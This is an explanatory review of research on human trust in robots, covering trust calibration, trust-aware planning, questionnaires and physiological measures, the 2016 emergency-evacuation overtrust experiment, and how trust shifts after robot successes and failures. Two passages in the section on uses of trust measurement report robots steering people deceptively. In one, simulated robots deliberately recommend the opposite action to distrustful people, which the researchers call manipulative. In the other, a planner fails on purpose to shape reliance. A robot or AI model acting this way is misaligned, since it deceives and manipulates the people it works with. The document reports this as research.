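# How people's trust in robots changes, and whether robots should adapt to it

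## What is trust in a robot, and why would a robot track it?

Trust in a robot is a person's attitude that the robot will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Researchers in human–robot interaction study how this attitude forms, how it changes as people watch a robot succeed or fail, and how it affects what people do. Some also build robots that estimate a person's trust and choose their actions partly based on that estimate.

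In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot arm clear a table together. The arm can handle everything on the table, including a wine glass. But when it moves towards the glass, people who are new to the robot stop it because they are afraid the glass will fall and break.

The person's doubt is a matter of trust. Stopping the arm is a matter of reliance, which is about what the person does. People rely on a robot when they let it act, follow its advice, or don't step in, and they intervene when they stop it or take over its task. Whether the arm would really have dropped the glass is a matter of its trustworthiness, which is how far it deserves trust given what it can do and how it behaves.

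Trust and reliance can easily differ. Someone with both hands full may let the arm carry on while doubting it, and someone who trusts the arm may take the glass anyway because it is quicker. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See on which much robot research builds, lists workload, self-confidence, time pressure and the effort of switching a machine on among the other influences on reliance. A robot that watches what people do can therefore measure their trust only indirectly.

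### Calibrated trust

The people who stopped the arm trusted it less than its abilities justified. This is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the robot can do, and calibrated trust is trust that matches it. Lee and See illustrate both mismatches with older kinds of automation. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of undertrust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

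In the table-clearing task, Chen and colleagues gave the human–robot team 3 points if the arm cleared the glass, took away 9 if it broke the glass, and gave nothing if the person stepped in. If the person believes the arm will succeed with probability *p*, letting it go ahead is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is better than stepping in only if *p* is above 0.75. The team lost no points for a dropped water bottle, so letting the arm try a bottle never lowers the expected score. Someone who wrongly puts the arm's chances at 60% is therefore still being consistent when they let it take the bottles and stop it at the glass.

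By the same calculation, a person can be right to rely on the arm even when they misjudge how reliable it is. If the arm succeeds 99 times in 100 and the person guesses 80, they undertrust it but still let it take the glass. Undertrust loses them points only when it lowers their estimate below the threshold for relying on the arm.

The idea of a "match" between trust and capability is also imprecise. A robot's capability might be a success rate, while researchers often record trust as a rating on a questionnaire, and there is no obvious way to compare 5 out of 7 with 90%. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, which is useful but doesn't specify the units.

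They also add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in what the machine can do produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the machine as a whole. A robot arm that is good with bottles and bad with glasses deserves more trust with bottles than with glasses, so a person with a single overall opinion of it will be wrong about at least one of them. Many robots represent a person's trust as a single number, which will be wrong for at least one task if the person trusts the arm differently with each.

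### Two definitions, and what a machine changes

Robot researchers have borrowed much of their thinking about trust from work on people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about colleagues, managers and subordinates, defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control them. That willingness depends partly on how much ability, benevolence and integrity the other party seems to have. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person apart from any profit, and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees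 don't trust that boss with bad news.

Lee and See instead define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes the person's intention to rely on the machine or not, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" belongs with the intentions, one step after the attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, combines the two definitions. In its model, a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention.

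This distinction matters for a robot. The person who lets the arm handle the bottle and stops it from handling the glass has the same attitude towards the arm both times, but the risk is different. A robot that ignored the risk would interpret the intervention as a sharp drop in trust, even though the person's opinion of the arm might not have changed.

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust may not fully apply to machines, because it covers only parties whom the person perceives as acting "with volition". They say that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A robot arm falls somewhere between the weather and a colleague. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people may attribute motives to it anyway, especially as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. They therefore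 replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it for that).

Chen and colleagues shorten the list further by assuming that people will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose, since both are working towards the same score, and that trust will therefore depend mainly on how able the robot seems. This seems reasonable for an arm that moves bottles, but less so for robots that keep people company. A review of robots for older adults, *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, separates performance-based trust, which concerns reliability and competence at a task, from relation-based trust, which is the acceptance of the robot as a trusted social agent.

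Lee and See point to another difference between trust in people and trust in machines. Trust between people is symmetrical, in that each is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and how each thinks the other sees them affects how they behave. They find no such symmetry between people and machines. A robot that estimates trust changes this only on its own side. It acts on a model of what the person thinks of it, and the person may not know the model exists.

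### What a person brings, and what they learn

Someone who stops the arm at its first move has not yet seen it do anything, so their trust must come from something other than its behavior. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) divides trust in robots into layers according to when it forms.

Propensity to trust is a person's general tendency to trust automated technology, which comes from their personality, culture and history with machines. Initial learned trust is trust in a particular robot before any interaction with it. It forms at first sight, or even earlier, from cues such as the robot's appearance, its reputation and what somebody has said it is for. Dynamic learned trust develops as the person works with the robot and compares its behaviour with what they expected. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that other schemes add situational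 trust, which varies with the surroundings and the person's current state.

The layers help explain why trust in machines need not develop in the same order as trust between people, which often begins with predictability and, if things go well, ends in something like faith. Lee and See observe that trust in a machine can begin with faith. A person may have read a clear statement of what the machine is for but know nothing about its past performance.

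During a task, a robot has to take a person's propensity to trust as given, but its behaviour can change their dynamic learned trust. "Trust dynamics" usually refers to the way trust changes from one event to the next.

### The feedback loop

Experience alone might bring people's trust to the right level, because if the arm is good, they will see that it is and trust it more.

Trust affects what people get to see of a machine. Lee and See point out that people are unlikely to use a machine they distrust, and if they don't use it they learn little about what it can do, so their trust is unlikely to grow. Every time the person takes the glass, they miss a chance to see that the arm could have carried it. Overtrust can also persist, because people may check a highly trusted machine less often, and their trust may keep growing even if it sometimes fails. The best reason for a robot to track trust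 is that, without intervention, people may never see the evidence that would correct a mistaken level of trust.

To act on its estimate of a person's trust, a robot needs a policy that uses it. In robotics, a policy is the rule by which a robot chooses its next action from what it knows. Under the policy "take the most valuable object left on the table", the robot goes straight for the glass, no matter how much the person opposite trusts it. A trust-aware policy bases the choice partly on estimated trust, for example "take bottles while estimated trust is low, and take the glass once trust is high enough".

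A trust-aware policy works in a loop of four steps, which *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes briefly.

1. The robot observes the person. Did they let it take the last bottle, or did they step in?
2. It estimates their trust from what they did and from its own record of successes and failures. Since trust is hidden, the estimate is often a spread of probabilities over possible levels.
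3. It predicts what each available action would lead to. This takes a model of trust dynamics, for how a success or failure would change the person's trust, and a trust-behaviour model, which is an assumption about how likely the person is to rely on the robot at each level of trust.
4. It chooses the action whose predicted results best serve its goal. The person responds, and the loop begins again.

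Suppose the robot estimates that the person's trust is low. If the arm goes for the glass now, the person will probably intervene, the team will score nothing, and the person will learn nothing about the arm's grip. If the arm takes a bottle first, the person will probably allow it, and the team will score a point. Trust will probably also rise a little, making the person more likely to let the arm take the glass later, for 3 points. Chen and colleagues built a planner that chooses actions this way and tested it on the table-clearing task.

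The third step is important. Robot planners have mostly used a model in which a person with little trust in a robot ignores it and uses their own judgement. Guo and colleagues also consider a person who does the opposite of what the robot recommends. The estimate of trust may be the same for both people, but the best advice to give them may be quite different.

The loop also doesn't specify the goal in the fourth step. The goal could be points, the highest possible trust, or trust that is as accurate as possible, and the loop would work in much the same way.

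### Three uses of a measurement

Designers can measure trust without building a robot that adapts to it. The oldest use of such measurements is to evaluate a design afterwards. People try a robot or see it at work, then fill in a questionnaire, and the designers learn whether to change something. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) work on this kind of evaluation for technology in general. They argue that designers should stop treating the highest score as the best one, and they read the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. The warning is sensible, but to tell whether someone overtrusts a system, designers also have to know how good the system is.

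A robot can also use a measurement of trust to decide what to tell a person. It might explain what it is about to do if the person seems to trust it too little, or warn them that it often drops glasses if they seem to trust it too much. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) lists transparency cues, explanations of the robot's intent and adaptive feedback among the strategies researchers have proposed for calibrating trust. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, want robots to make their intentions and goals clear, so that people can understand what a robot is doing and keep control over it.

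Finally, a measurement can change what the robot does, such as which object it picks up, in what order, or whether it attempts the glass at all. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that contain a mathematical model of trust. It describes a shift from using trust to judge how acceptable a design is to using it as a variable in the robot's own decisions. Until recently, according to the review, such models seldom influenced how a robot behaved. Because the review includes only papers with a mathematical model of trust, it can't show how common this use is in robotics at large.

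The dispute over whether robots should adapt to measured trust concerns the last two uses, changing what the robot communicates and changing what it does. Both affect the person whose trust is being measured during the task itself, whereas a questionnaire at the end of a trial may change only the next version of the robot. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, a robot that predicted distrustful people would go against its recommendations deliberately recommended the opposite of the action it was trying to bring about. The researchers called this "manipulative" and proposed changing the robot's goal to discourage it.

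The line between communicating and acting is not very firm. The robot arm at the table cannot speak, so it can convey its limits only by moving. Chen and colleagues' planner can make it fail with a bottle on purpose, so that a person who trusts it too much will step in when it reaches for a glass it is likely to drop. The person could not tell that failure from a real one just by watching.

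## How is trust measured, and does it predict what people do?

The simplest way to find out how much someone trusts a robot is to ask them. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, reviewed 33 experiments on trust in robots from 2018 and 2019, most of which used a questionnaire. Some researchers used a questionnaire that others had already tested, and some wrote their own.

### Questionnaires

One of the oldest trust questionnaires comes from Bonnie Muir, a psychologist who studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the short form that robot researchers use, people answer four questions: how far they can predict what the machine will do, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with future situations, and how much they trust it overall. These questions are mostly about performance, so they suit a robot arm that clears tables. They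 don't cover whether the person thinks the robot is honest or means well, which matters more for a companion robot.

Researchers can also ask such questions about one task at a time. In two experiments that Law and Scheutz describe, people watched a robot do one task and then answered Muir's questions about other tasks it might do. Their trust carried over more readily to tasks similar to the one they had seen.

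The Trust in Automated Systems scale (TAS), which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable. Researchers often combine all twelve into one score, so someone who finds a robot dependable but is wary of it can get the same middling score as someone with no opinion.

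Ullman and Malle designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) for robots. People rate how well words such as "reliable" and "sincere" fit the robot, and the words form four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two are about performance and the others about the robot as a social partner, so a researcher can see whether a mistake made the robot look clumsy or dishonest. People can also say that a word doesn't apply instead of rating it. This is sensible, since it's not clear what it would mean for a robot arm to be sincere, but researchers then have to compare scores based on different numbers of ratings.

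A basic check on any questionnaire is internal consistency, which means that a person's answers to questions about the same thing should agree. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, apply this and other checks to trust questionnaires. They want the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, to be above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one, but below about 0.95 for either, because a higher value suggests that the questions merely repeat each other. Even a good alpha doesn't show that the questions are about trust, since questions about how much somebody likes a robot would get consistent answers too.

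Two sound questionnaires may also measure different kinds of trust. Yamani, Long and colleagues compared the TAS with a newer scale by Chancey and colleagues in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024). They used a statistical method that finds which answers vary together, and found two constructs instead of one. An experiment that raises trust on one scale might therefore leave it unchanged on the other.

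### One question, asked repeatedly

Researchers who want to follow trust through a task often ask a single question after each event, such as "How much do you trust the robot now?", because people don't want to fill in twelve ratings each time.

*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared a single question about trust with the TAS and the MDMT in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. The researchers recommend the single question only for situations with distinct breaks in trust. This limit matters if a robot needs to detect whether successfully handling one more bottle has changed a person's trust. On a seven-point scale, the smallest possible change is one point for a single answer and a twelfth of a point for the average of twelve answers. A single question also can't show which aspect of trust has changed, and it has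 no internal consistency to check.

Researchers can plot repeated ratings as a curve and summarise each person by the area under it. To get the area, they average each pair of neighbouring ratings, multiply each average by the time between the two ratings, and add up the results. Suppose three people rate a robot at the start of a task, after one minute and after two. The first person answers 2, 4, 6. The second answers 6, 4, 2, and the third answers 4 each time. The area is 8 for all three.

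The area is therefore a reasonable measure of trust over the whole task, and it includes ratings that a questionnaire at the end would miss. But it cannot distinguish someone who has come to trust the robot from someone who has stopped trusting it. When a robot is about to reach for a wine glass, the latest rating is much more useful than the area.

### Watching what people do

Asking people how much they trust a robot also interrupts them. In *Modelling Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, Ahmad, Alzahrani and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers usually give questionnaires before or after an interaction, whereas a robot can observe behaviour during it. They list four kinds of behaviour, taken from Law and Scheutz, that researchers have treated as signs of trust.

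Intervention is the easiest trust-related behavior to count. Chen and colleagues recorded how often people stopped a robot arm as it cleared a table, and treated fewer interventions as more trust. But people also stop a robot because the stakes are high, or because they would rather do the job themselves.

Delegation means choosing whether a robot, or which robot, should do a task. In one experiment in Law and Scheutz's review, people chose a robot over a human for a dangerous task and a human over a robot for a menial one. They also said they had more trust in whichever they chose. People may have chosen the robot for the dangerous task because they would rather a robot got hurt than a human, so the choice alone doesn't show that they think robots are better at dangerous work.

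People may also change how they behave around a robot. Pedestrians in a virtual street stayed closer to self-driving cars that they trusted more, and spent longer jaywalking in front of them. Their scores on a questionnaire based on Muir's work were consistent with this behaviour. Such measures don't interrupt people, but each is specific to one setting. There is no obvious way to compare how close someone gets to a car with whether they leave a wine glass to a robot arm.

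Finally, people may show trust by seeking or following a robot's advice. Participants in one experiment accepted more suggestions from a robot that had answered correctly at their first meeting than from one that had answered incorrectly. They also rated their trust in the correct robot's advice higher. Following advice is a weak sign of trust when the person already agreed with it, so researchers learn most from cases where the robot contradicts the person.

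All of these measure trust in a robot's performance better than trust in it as a social partner, for which Law and Scheutz found few objective measures. Ahmad and colleagues say that researchers have mostly used the four kinds of behaviour separately, and propose combining them. This requires a mathematical model of how trust produces behaviour.

### Signals from the body

Some researchers try to infer trust from signals that people don't choose to send. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, and eye trackers record where they look. A robot could in principle read these signals continuously without asking people any questions, though this raises questions about privacy.

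The reasoning is clearest for eye tracking. Someone who trusts a machine shouldn't need to keep checking it, so more looking should mean less trust. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring in earlier studies. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) People who trusted a machine more tended to look at it less, but trust accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in looking. The evidence is thin, since the average comes from one experiment with 35 people and one with 6.

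How much people look at an automated task can also change for reasons other than trust. In one study that Patton describes, people looked at the task less as their workload went up, and they also trusted the automation less. An eye-tracking measure that counted less looking as more trust would have shown trust rising when it was falling.

EEG and skin conductance are harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance what trust should look like in them. Researchers therefore train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort recordings into categories such as "trust" and "distrust". If the labels come from questionnaire answers, the classifier learns to predict those answers, including any faults in the questionnaire. If researchers label a recording "distrust" whenever the machine has just failed, the classifier may learn to detect surprise. Skin conductance also rises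 with excitement, fear and effort, and a robot that moves quickly near a person could cause any of these.

The accuracy of such a classifier means little without a baseline. If people report trust in 80% of the recordings, a program that always answers "trust" is 80% accurate without learning anything from the data. It also matters whether the researchers tested the classifier on new people or only on new recordings from the people it was trained on, because a robot that meets strangers needs a classifier that works on new people.

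### No agreed measure

Researchers have many ways to measure trust but still don't agree on which to use. Patton cites a 2021 review that counted more than 30 measures. Law and Scheutz wrote in 2019 that there was no accepted way to evaluate trust in robots, which made results hard to compare across experiments. In 2025, *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* reached much the same conclusion about robots for older adults. The studies it covers, from 2013 to 2024, took place mostly in laboratories, relied on self-reports, and often recruited healthy people without age-related disabilities. The paper proposes a framework that combines self-reports with objective measures. In 2026 Vinanzi and colleagues still described trust as difficult to define, because it covers such a wide range of situations.

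Razin and Feigh are more optimistic. They blame the confusion partly on researchers who give different names to similar things. After matching up the terms, they argue that the better questionnaires are converging on a common model of trust. That would be progress, but it wouldn't establish that people's answers predict what they do.

### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Patton tested whether trust predicts what people do by collecting published correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how far they relied on it, which she calls "dependence". Dependence could mean switching a machine on or agreeing with its recommendations. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance between people. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the 0.71 came from an experiment with 6 people.

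In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the published version of the review, Patton and Wickens (2024) also describe the average correlation as quite low. They conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

A correlation of 0.15 is too low for trust and reliance to be used as substitutes for each other. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, but it would have to be severe to explain a figure this low. Even if half the variation in each measure were noise, the standard correction would only raise the correlation to 0.3.

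A better objection is that these correlations compare different people, while a robot usually needs to detect changes in one person's trust. People use rating scales differently, and one person's 5 may express as much confidence as another's 6. This would weaken the correlation across people even if each person relied on the machine more whenever their own trust went up. People also often rely on a machine only when their trust in it passes a threshold. Someone who puts the arm's chances with the wine glass at 80% and someone who puts them at 99% are both above the 75% threshold, so they should behave the same way despite the difference in their trust.

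When researchers made automation more reliable, people trusted it more and relied on it more. In several studies, trust statistically accounted for part of the effect of reliability on reliance. People also gave the robots higher trust ratings, and accepted their advice more often, when the robots' first answers were right than when they were wrong. So changing a machine's performance can shift a group's trust and reliance together, even though a person's trust rating is a poor predictor of whether they will rely on the machine more than someone else does.

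However, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. A robot that estimates trust from behaviour alone, and assumes that trust and reliance rise at the same rate, could therefore miss much of an increase in trust.

These reviews cover automation in general, much of it alarms and decision aids. Robots may be different because they move around and can hurt people, but there is no obvious reason why that would make ratings predict behaviour better.

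### Why reliance changes when trust doesn't

Risk is the easiest influence to calculate. If success gains *G* points, failure loses *L*, and stepping in scores nothing, relying on the robot has the higher expected score when the person thinks its chance of success is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). If breaking the wine glass lost only 1 point, this threshold would fall from 75% to 25%, and people who had been stopping the arm might let it go ahead without trusting it any more.

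People do respond to stakes in this way. In a driving-simulator experiment that Law and Scheutz describe, participants could take control from an automated car. Those who believed that a crash would bring a small electric shock took over more often, although the car drove no better or worse. When the researchers asked why, these participants said they didn't trust the car. Asking people about trust may therefore not separate it from risk, since they may describe a reaction to risk as distrust. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, a review of theory and experiments, concludes that both the presence of risk and how risky a situation seems affect whether people act as though they trust automation.

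Self-confidence matters because people who don't rely on a robot usually have to do the job themselves. Two people may both think that a robot succeeds 80% of the time. If one expects to succeed 95% of the time alone and the other 60%, only the second has a good reason to use it. In Patton's first experiment, people did a simulated warehouse job with optional automation, and they used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the job harder changed neither their self-confidence nor how much they used the automation, which fits this explanation.

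Heavier workload increased reliance in some studies but not in others. Patton cites several in which it did, as might be expected, since a busy person has less time to check a machine or take over from it. The three experiments in her review that varied workload and measured both trust and reliance or monitoring gave mixed results. In one, people under heavier load trusted an aid more and acted on its alerts more often, but were less inclined to assume all was well when it gave no alert. In another, load changed neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task less.

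Patton's later experiments suggest one reason for the inconsistency, which is that people may not notice a modest increase in difficulty and so have no reason to change how much they use the automation. When people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, their use of automation differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, how demanding people found the task influenced how much they used the automation.

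People may also rely on a robot out of habit. Someone who has let a robot arm clear forty tables may let it clear the next one without thinking, even if something they read that morning has lowered their opinion of robots. Switching a machine on or off also takes effort, so people may leave it as it is. In both cases, how much they rely on the machine reflects their past trust more than their present trust.

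### The emergency evacuation experiment

The best-known case of people relying on a robot they had reason to doubt is an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them what the study was about, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, where they closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

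Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke, lit up in red, with its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had entered the building through a different door, which had exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had watched it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected that half to ignore it.

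Thirteen people is a small group, though. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it go wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance that all thirteen would follow it. The result rules out the idea that most people abandon a robot in these conditions after one bad performance, but some people still might.

The remaining 16 volunteers took part in smaller exploratory tests. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six others, it made its mistake during the emergency, by pointing to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the door. Gizmodo reported that two people squeezed past the furniture and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again. Of all 42 volunteers,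 37 followed the robot, 2 waited with it and 3 took the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016).

The paper's title treats this as overtrust. What the researchers observed was reliance, and there are several ways to explain it.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" and that people overestimate what robots know. But following it may also have been reasonable. The familiar way out was full of smoke, and the robot pointed somewhere else. Someone who thought the robot was a poor guide to conference rooms could still suppose that somebody had programmed it with the safest exit. This explains the main result well, but it doesn't explain as well why two people climbed into a dark room.

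People may also have been cooperating with the experiment. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that the volunteers might have known they weren't in danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a similar result from a 2015 study by Salem and colleagues, in which people obeyed a robot partly because they were keen to take part in a scientific experiment and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers.

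*The Development of Overtrust* gives nearly the opposite explanation, that a feeling of real danger makes people more likely to overtrust a robot, perhaps because they hand over responsibility to it. The other explanation only works if the volunteers weren't frightened, so measuring how much danger each person felt would help to decide between the two.

It is also possible that people in emergencies follow directions from almost anything. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, note that most people in real emergencies stay calm and comply closely with instructions. Comparing the robot with a lit arrow on the wall would be a good test of how much the robot itself contributed.

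Robinette's team had expected something different because people in their simulations didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette (2015) also found a significant loss of trust after a single robot failure in a navigation task. The team studied time pressure in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), where people in a virtual maze chose whether to use a robot for guidance. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) argues that laboratories and emergencies differ, so researchers can't assume that results from one will carry over to the other. He writes that people who are fleeing tend to react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

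Later work has repeated part of the 2016 result, that most people will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit. Nayyar and colleagues paid people $50 to follow a robot to a task room and read a paper. After four minutes an experimenter set off smoke alarms, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant exit they hadn't used before. Of the 14 people in this condition, 12 followed it. The robot hadn't failed earlier in this condition, so the result doesn't show whether people forgive an earlier failure.

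Experiments like this are difficult to run, so Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built a virtual-reality emergency for *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Some evidence supports virtual reality as a fair substitute. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical evacuation in virtual reality, following a plan registered in advance. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot all closely matched the physical version. If immersive simulations do reproduce real behaviour, the difference between Robinette's results in a smoke-filled hallway and in his earlier simulations may be due less to real smoke than to the details of the tasks.

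Other people in the building may also affect whether someone follows a robot, and the volunteers in Robinette's hallway had no crowd to follow. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) simulated an emergency in which a crowd moved one way while the robot pointed another. Participants were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained itself. Wagner also cites another team's simulated evacuation, in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

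## How does trust change when a robot succeeds or fails?

Researchers observe only one decision per person in an evacuation. To track how trust changes, they need a longer task in which the robot fails at times they choose and people rate their trust along the way.

### A robot that took wrong turns

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people drive a real robot through a slalom course by remote control. According to *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013), drivers had to pass each gate on the correct side, avoid obstacles, finish quickly and do other small tasks at the same time. They could switch between an autonomous mode, in which the robot drove itself, and a shared mode, in which they drove and the robot helped keep them safe. They had so much to do that they needed the autonomous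 mode to finish in time, but the researchers had programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at some gates.

The wrong turns came early in some runs and midway or late in others. After each one, a recorded message told the driver how many there had been and what penalty they carried, according to *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, in which Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalyzed the data. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a sample of 24.

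The drops in reliability affected people's trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. Desai and colleagues used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, and found that people's trust was more strongly tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

People can blame a robot for their own mistakes, so their trust in it may not depend only on how well it performs. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people can't tell its failures from their own. Among drivers who switched modes after a warning, those who had let more warnings build up trusted the robot less but spent more of the run in autonomous mode. In an experiment by Mason and colleagues, a small robot advised 12 people on how to get through a maze. One participant drove the wrong way and then gave the robot low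 ratings for heading in the wrong direction, although it had recommended the most efficient route.

Only 39 of the 400 mode switches in the slalom data followed a warning. A robot that looked for changes in trust only after its own mistakes would therefore miss most of the times people took control or gave it back.

*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) describes a second experiment, which measured trust during the run as well as with a questionnaire at the end. The main experiment had 12 drivers and a version with feedback had 16 more, according to *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco's talk about the team's work. The drivers' pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and secondary tasks, so the robot's mistakes could cost them money. The measurements during the run showed that trust fell after early drops in the robot's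 reliability, a loss that did not show up in the questionnaire. They also showed that trust had inertia, meaning it was slow to change.

In the version with feedback, the robot indicated how confident it was. This changed how people divided the driving between themselves and the robot, but the change was unrelated to their trust. Yanco describes the new division as better, though it came with more workload and switching. So a robot can change how much people rely on it by indicating when it is unsure, even if their opinion of it stays the same.

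### One success, one failure

A slalom run contains too many events to show how each one affects trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how single successes and failures change trust, although it used a computer program instead of a robot. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Later, in each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

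| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The fairest comparison of successes and failures keeps the person's own answers the same. When people were right both times, trust in the aid rose 1.2 points after good advice and fell 3.7 after bad advice, about three times as much. When they were wrong both times, it rose 1.6 points after good advice and fell 4.2 after bad advice, about 2.6 times as much.

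The person's own performance mattered too. Good advice raised trust more when the person had first answered wrongly. Bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led someone to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how things turned out. This is a mistake if people are judging the aid's accuracy, since the advice was wrong both times, but less obviously so if they are judging how much harm the aid can do them.

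### Three regularities

In related work that the paper summarises, Yang and others describe three regularities in trust dynamics.

The first is continuity, which means that trust moves in steps from its previous level. Someone whose trust is at 80 will usually drop to about 76 after seeing the aid fail, not to the level of someone who never trusted it. In a 1992 experiment, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust after every trial. Lee and Moray modelled each rating from the previous one, the plant's output and whether a pump had just failed. To estimate trust, a robot therefore needs data on the person's previous level of trust as well as on what has just happened.

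The second is negativity bias, meaning that failures lower trust more than successes raise it. In the pasteurisation experiment, trust rose slightly while a pump worked and fell sharply after each of two faults. Failures were rare in that experiment, but Yang and colleagues found the same asymmetry when the aid failed in up to 30% of trials, which suggests that rarity alone doesn't explain it.

The third is stabilisation, which means that an average person's trust changes less as they gain experience with the same machine. The changes would have to shrink. Suppose instead that every success added 1.5 points and every failure took away 4. Trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time would then rise by 0.95 points per trial on average, and 100 trials would take someone who started at 50 well past the top of the scale.

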